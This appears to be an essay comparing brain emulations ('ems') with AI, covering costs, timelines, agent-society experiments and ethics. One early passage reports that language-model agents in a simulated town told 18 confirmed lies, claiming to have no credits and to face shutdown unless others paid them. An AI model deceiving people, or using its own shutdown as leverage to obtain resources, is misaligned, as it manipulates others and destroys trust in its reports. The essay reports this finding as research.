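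Akkil and colleagues at the company Emergence AI ran a longer experiment in which institutions had real consequences. They built five copies of a town with more than 40 locations, live news and New York's weather. Each town had ten agents with the same jobs and the same rules against theft, violence and arson. Agents could die by running out of energy, and with a 70 per cent vote they could change the rules, redistribute resources or delete a member. The towns differed only in the language model behind the agents. The table shows the results after 15 days.

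| Language model | Survivors out of 10 | Crime | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98 per cent in favour, and 32 new constitutional articles |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 12 new articles |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Violence and arson from the start | A few proposals and no new articles |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little | No votes |
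| A mixture of all four | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 15 new articles |

Self-government lasted the full 15 days in some towns, but it sometimes had little substance. The mixed town approved a proposal for a new member, wrote a welcome protocol and published a welcome letter, but the member never appeared. The Claude town had no crime but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent some, when it still had credits according to the town's ledger.

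The agents also behaved differently depending on which other agents they lived with. Grok agents in a town of their own broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions, but the three in the mixed town did so in only 0.4 per cent. Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each town and say that repeat runs had similar outcomes. The models were cheap versions, so the results can't be used to rank the companies that made them. But they show that a society of agents can collapse or govern itself under the same laws.

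### Copies as experimental subjects

If researchers can run the same town five times and change one thing, they can do a controlled experiment of a kind that social scientists rarely can. In an essay on Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that the difficulty of such experiments is why psychology and economics have advanced more slowly than physics and chemistry. For example, people who meditate differ from people who don't in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of meditation. Randomly assigning people to meditate avoids this problem, but it takes many participants to average out their differences, which two copies of one person wouldn't have at the start.

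Suppose meditation raises life satisfaction by half a point on a ten-point scale, and people's scores have a standard deviation of two points. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, an ordinary trial needs about

15.7 × (2 / 0.5)² ≈ 250 people in each group.

Now suppose one copy of each person meditates and another doesn't, and that without meditation the difference between two copies would have a standard deviation of only half a point. The trial then needs about

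7.8 × (0.5 / 0.5)² ≈ 8 pairs.

Karnofsky also suggests that someone could have copies of themselves hear the same argument from speakers who appear to be of different races or sexes, to find out whether prejudice affects their judgement. He adds that the copies' informed consent would need protection.

If all eight pairs in the small trial are copies of one woman, researchers learn only what meditation does for her, and someone else might hate it. They would still need copies of many different people to learn about people in general. This would be easier in a society like Hanson's, where testing one pair from each of the 1,000 leading clans would cover most of the workforce.

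Chance could also make copies diverge more than the calculation assumes. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran a world of 50 agents ten times from identical starting conditions, for about 70 hours each time. The agents had no assigned goals and could post publicly, send private messages or join groups. At intervals, the researchers copied each agent and gave the copy a personality test outside the world, so the questions couldn't affect the original.

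In all ten worlds, the agents talked widely at first and then settled into a few lasting pairs. Of 37 measures of their behaviour, 32 were stable across runs. Some pairs also recurred, and those that appeared in at least five worlds were 2.7 times as common as expected from chance and the agents' general sociability. But many friendships appeared in one world and not in another. One run of a copied society might therefore reliably show how many friends people make, but not who becomes friends with whom. The recurring pairs also depended on the choice of model and characters, since Alisch and colleagues could establish them in only one configuration.

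Researchers have tried to get some of the benefits of copying people without emulating brains. In 2024 Park and a larger team interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and had it answer questions as that person. The simulated respondents matched about 69 per cent of the real people's answers to a standard social survey. The people matched only 81 per cent of their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the models did about 85 per cent as well as the people. Models given only basic demographic facts scored about 71 per cent on the same scale, which means much of the accuracy did not depend on the interviews.

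Later tests were less encouraging. Olivier Toubia and colleagues built "digital twins" of about 2,000 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions. When researchers tried the twins on 19 new studies in 2025, the correlation between a twin's answers and the real person's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's. A record of someone's answers may show their settled opinions but not how they would react to something new. An em would contain far more of the person, if the scan and brain model were good enough.

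There are similar doubts about simulations of whole populations. *Sentipolis* (2026) cites AgentSociety, a platform with thousands of agents, as reporting patterns that match how real information spreads and how real people respond to policies. But *Coupling Macro Dynamics and Micro States for Long-Horizon Social Simulation* (2026) argues that most such systems lose important information over long runs and match real trends only weakly. A simulation that merely looks plausible after a few days is not enough for an economist to test a new tax.

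### Which findings apply to digital people?

We can learn little about digital people from the low hardware requirements of agent societies. Alisch and colleagues ran their 50 agents on 32 H100 chips, less than one chip per agent, while one digital person would need about 1,250 chips by the memory estimate given earlier. The agents also did nothing between notifications or scheduled checks.

When registering a new member is almost free, as on Moltbook, the number of members means very little. At one point, four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments on Moltbook, until the platform intervened. Digital people would be expensive compared with these accounts, but a wealthy clan could use copies in the same way to dominate a public debate.

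The speed of interaction would matter too. Half of the first comments on Moltbook arrived within 55 seconds of a post, and comments peaked at 2.2 million in a day, more than human moderators could read. A digital person running at 1,000 times human speed would experience those 55 seconds as about 15 hours, long enough to write a careful reply. Fast discussion therefore wouldn't have to be as shallow as it was on Moltbook, but humans would still struggle to follow it.

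The evidence on conformity is mixed. Alisch and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which groups of agents agreed with one another more than people do, but this may come from how companies train language models, and digital people might argue much more. In the Emergence World towns, an agent with the job of risk researcher broke the rules in 0.07 per cent of its actions when it ran on Claude in the mixed town, and in 3.6 per cent when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok town. The model seemed to matter more than the job, although the agents' neighbours differed too. In a town of copies of one person, that person's faults could likewise appear in every profession.

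Software agents are weak evidence of how people with human needs would behave. An agent's energy is a number in a database, and nobody has established that agents feel anything. *Digital Minds in 2025* (Caviola, Saad and Millership, 2026), a review of the field, quotes Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, as claiming there is "zero evidence" that AI is conscious. The review also reports Robert Long's reply that the research Suleyman cites found no obvious technical barrier to building conscious systems soon. The Grok agents destroyed their town in four days, but they had no children to protect and perhaps no fear of dying, whereas digital people would have the same reasons as anyone else to stop the destruction.

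## Would artificial intelligence make digital people unnecessary?

The agents in these simulated towns need far less hardware than a digital person, and nobody had to scan a brain to make them. If such software eventually does everything an employer would want from an em, there will be little money in making ems.

Hanson's scenario assumed that human-level AI would not come first. In a section of his 1994 paper headed "If A.I. Is Hard", he argued that even if machines beat people at many particular tasks, losing a large fraction of human labour would still cut output by a large fraction, so a way to copy workers would be very valuable. Loyal human-level AIs would remove that value. Having them, he wrote, would be like owning a hundred slaves as skilled as yourself, and there would be hardly any point in working. He based his view that AI is hard on nine years in AI research and admitted that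 many colleagues disagreed. In a footnote he suggested that the computers of 1994 might be powerful enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer, his example of a worker who could be copied.

*The Age of Em* also assumes that ems will arrive before human-level AI. According to Scott Alexander's review on Slate Star Codex, Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability. At that rate, reaching human ability would take 200 to 400 years, while Hanson expected ems within about a century. Alexander objected that formal surveys of AI researchers gave much earlier dates, and that Hanson had not asked neuroscientists the same question about their field. He also pointed out that engineers usually build a new technology before they understand the biological version, as when they built cars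 without muscles and the Wright brothers' first aeroplane without flapping wings.

Hanson was more confident that ems would come before human-level AI than about when they would arrive. In Overcoming Bias' *Researcher Returns Diminish*, he says that even if ems take many centuries, they will come before human-level AI made by "the usual methods", which he says include statistics. His later position seems to allow for faster progress. The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming* lists the topics of an interview with him, including a comparison of ems with language models and "full human level AI in the next 60-90 years". Another listed topic is that chess and routine benchmarks are poor predictors.

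Progress in AI up to late 2026 has made the condition less likely to be met. Hanson's best argument for ems was that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. Machine learning turned out to have the same advantage, since training produces programs that write, reason and code even though their makers only partly understand how they work. The condition still holds in its strict economic form, because output would collapse if people stopped working tomorrow. But it has to keep holding until ems arrive, probably for decades, and that now looks unlikely.

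### Too late and too expensive

The 2026 memo *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition* makes the most detailed case that ems will arrive after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. It estimates that AGI will probably arrive within five to ten years, and human brain emulation in the mid-2040s at the earliest. Even that date mostly refers to simulating a brain for a few seconds. Most current brain models leave out the slow changes in synapses by which a brain learns, so a person who ran on one could not form a lasting memory.

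Those changes may be the hardest part to get right. People can lose a lot of brain tissue and still talk and think, which suggests that moment-to-moment signalling tolerates errors. Learning and mood are easier to disrupt. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An em with slightly wrong rules for learning might therefore be herself at first and then gradually change.

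AGI would speed up only some of the remaining work. The memo estimates that scanning one human brain in a year would require about 16,000 microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 laboratory workers or their robotic equivalent. Preparing the tissue takes at least several weeks, neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature, and a careful team would complete a mouse brain first. The whole sequence would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and could easily take more than a year.

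The first ems would also be expensive. The memo's central estimate is 20,000 H100 chips per em, sixteen times the figure used earlier for memory, because the memo assumes that each synapse takes far more than one byte to store. At $2 an hour per chip, an em would cost $40,000 an hour. It also couldn't run very fast. The model has to update every neuron 10,000 times for each second of experience, and all the chips must finish one update before any can start the next. At five times human speed, each update has to finish in 20 microseconds, which is feasible. At 1,000 times human speed, which Hanson considers typical, each update has to finish in a tenth of a microsecond, and light travels only 30 metres in that time.

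| Source of one hour's skilled work | Cost |
|---|---|
| Senior human employee | $200 |
| Em at five times human speed | $8,000 |
| Em at human speed | $40,000 |

If computing prices halve every two years, an em would cost no more than the human employee within 11 to 15 years. Cheaper computing would not change the ratio between an em's cost and an AI's, because both run on the same chips. By the memo's arithmetic, a language model writes a 2,000-word document for a few cents, about a millionth of what an em would cost for the same job.

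Hanson partly answers this in Overcoming Bias' *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. He argues that machines have been gaining on people largely because computer hardware improves and brains do not. Once human minds run on computers too, artificial software loses that advantage. This is true, but a computer running an em uses nearly all its computation to imitate cells, whereas an AI's program is made for the chip. The imitation might take much less computation if engineers could train a smaller network to copy the em's behaviour. According to the memo, this could work for the next few seconds of someone's responses, but probably wouldn't capture how a person changes over years.

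These estimates are rough, and the memo acknowledges relying heavily on the AI system Claude for calculations and drafting. The cost per em could be wrong by a factor of a hundred if a much simpler brain model is enough. The comparison with AI would still hold even with an error of that size.

### What $100 million would buy

The memo also discusses whether anyone should pay to speed up emulation for safety reasons. Some people hope that copies of trusted researchers could help humanity keep control of advanced AI. The memo finds only one situation in which earlier ems would matter much, where governments have agreed to halt AI development but the halt might collapse before ems are ready.

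It estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring ems forward by 0.3 months. If building them takes T months and the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, arriving Δ months sooner helps with probability of roughly

h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is greatest when h = 1/T. With T = 12 and Δ = 0.3, it is about 0.9 per cent, which the memo lowers to 0.3 per cent because the timing will probably not be ideal. The memo then assumes a 1 per cent chance that such a halt happens and ems are useful, and a cut of ten percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if ems are ready in time. Multiplying the three figures gives a risk reduction of three in a million. The memo calls this poor value, although the first $10 million would buy about half the benefit.

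The result depends mostly on the 1 per cent, which is a guess. Someone who thinks a halt is ten times as likely should find the investment ten times as good. The calculation also leaves out everything people might want from emulation later, including longer lives.

One reader replied that the memo was correct and important, and regretted that so few people were reading it. The other replies were mostly about the use of AI in writing the memo. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a dialogue on a proposal by the researcher known as davidad, disagrees more strongly. It presents uploading as a way to run safety researchers faster, perhaps with a better guarantee of good values than a language model offers. The speed limit described above weakens the first claim. Against the second, the memo argues that researchers can inspect and test an AI more thoroughly than a person, and that even a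 trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy after such a strange change of circumstances.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* warns that a partly successful project may simply produce better AI, because it is easier to get some of the brain's abilities into a computer than all of them. One reply to that essay makes an exception for mapping the brain's wiring. The memo considers the effect on AI progress tiny, because recent AI owes little to neuroscience, and estimates that $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by about a day.

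### If AI comes first

Karnofsky agrees with the memo about the order of events but disagrees about how much that order matters. His *Most Important Century* series on Cold Takes names advanced AI as the most likely cause of explosive growth, and he expects such AI to produce digital people soon afterwards. He says any technology that could copy minds and control their surroundings would have similar effects, and that digital people are just the easiest example to picture.

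He is right that AI could produce digital people quickly, and the memo's own estimate of a year or more after AGI is soon by historical standards. But if AI came first, different people would become digital. In Hanson's world, employers choose whom to copy, so a few hundred outstanding workers become billions. Employers who already had cheap AI would have no reason to do this. On the lowest estimate given earlier, a digital person has to earn 90 cents an hour to pay for hardware and electricity. If an AI does the same work for 10 cents, she can't live on her wages. She needs savings, a public allowance, or someone who will pay because they want her in particular to exist. The first large group might be people who were dying, followed by their families. They would be much more varied than Hanson's ems, and their situation would not push them to copy themselves for work.

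AI systems might also become digital people themselves. A digital person need not come from a scan, and experts in the survey described earlier thought the first digital mind much more likely to come from machine learning than from a simulated brain. Others, such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth, hold that only living systems are conscious; *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* summarises his prize-winning essay. If Seth is wrong, AI companies could create an enormous population of persons without meaning to. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) warn that developers must avoid both creating AI that threatens humanity and mistreating AI that deserves moral consideration, and that avoiding one danger can make the other worse. For example, a company might deceive a model to test its loyalty, then retrain it when it fails, which is a sensible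 precaution if the model is a tool but much more troubling if it is a person.

### Workers with nothing left but work

Even if ems came first, competition might gradually turn them into something like AI tools. Alexander thinks this would begin with drugs. An em has no heart or liver to damage, so an employer could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to one part of her brain and reload a saved copy if it went wrong. A worker who started daydreaming would get a larger dose. Employers would then control the brain's reward centres directly and could make a worker want nothing except the task in front of her, which Alexander considers worse than slavery.

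He then applies the same logic beyond workers. A company that makes car batteries replaces its staff with robots, its inventor with a search program and its chief executive with an algorithm. Banks run by software replace shareholders who wanted yachts. The batteries now go into lorries that carry materials to other automated companies, instead of into family cars. Each step raises efficiency, and the economy ends up growing fast but serving nobody.

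Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* treats AI and emulation as two routes to minds greater than ours, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*. Bostrom imagined a similar outcome, which he called a "Disneyland without children", in which competition breaks minds into separate modules that firms combine as needed, until no whole mind remains that could enjoy anything.

Hanson replies that human minds are hard to edit. He wrote in 1994 that evolution itself mostly left the brain's old systems alone and wrapped new ones around them. This is a good answer to Bostrom, since nobody can cut a mind into useful modules without knowing how its parts work together. It is a weaker answer to Alexander, because people can change minds without understanding them. Doctors prescribed stimulants long before they could explain attention, and an em laboratory could try a thousand crude changes on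 identical copies and keep whichever raised output. Hanson mentioned such experiments, including drugs and torture, and said that someone would probably run them if they worked. He hoped that ordinary human variety would make them unnecessary. He also accepted that the em era would end once people learned to redesign minds or build cheap AI.

Cheap AI would remove much of the motive for altering workers, because an employer who wants tireless obedience could buy software that never had leisure in the first place. It would also bring Alexander's automated economy closer, but the last steps of his story are less certain than the first. The profit motive that leads a company to replace its staff gives its owners no reason to replace themselves. For owners to be replaced, they would have to lose their property or be outgrown over generations by funds that reinvest everything.

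### Which changes need persons?

If AI can supply the labour, some of the changes described in earlier sections would happen without digital people. Others would happen only if there were people living in the virtual worlds.

| Change | Would AI without an inner life be enough? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | Yes | Output depends on what workers do, not on what they feel |
| Collapse of human wages | Yes | Employers compare cost and quality |
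| A permanent dictatorship | Mostly | AI could replace soldiers and police, but an ageless human ruler has to be digital |
| Experiments on copies of people | Only if it behaves like particular humans | The results have to apply to somebody |
| A vast population living on subsistence wages | No | A tool has running costs but no standard of living |
| Failure of one person, one vote | No, unless the law gives it votes | A state can refuse to count tools |
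| Puzzles about punishment and inheritance | Mostly no | They arise when copies can suffer, or share a past and a family |
| Survival through uploading | No | It concerns a human who hopes to wake up |
| An enormous number of good or bad lives | No | Lives without experience are neither |

AI could therefore cause the jump in growth and disrupt long-standing wage patterns before anyone scanned a brain. It is less clear whether AI alone would make institutions fail. Companies and courts would have to adapt to AI agents that copy themselves, but a legislature could deny those agents votes and let their owners switch them off, which would wrong nobody if the agents felt nothing. Treating a scanned citizen the same way would take away rights she had before the scan.
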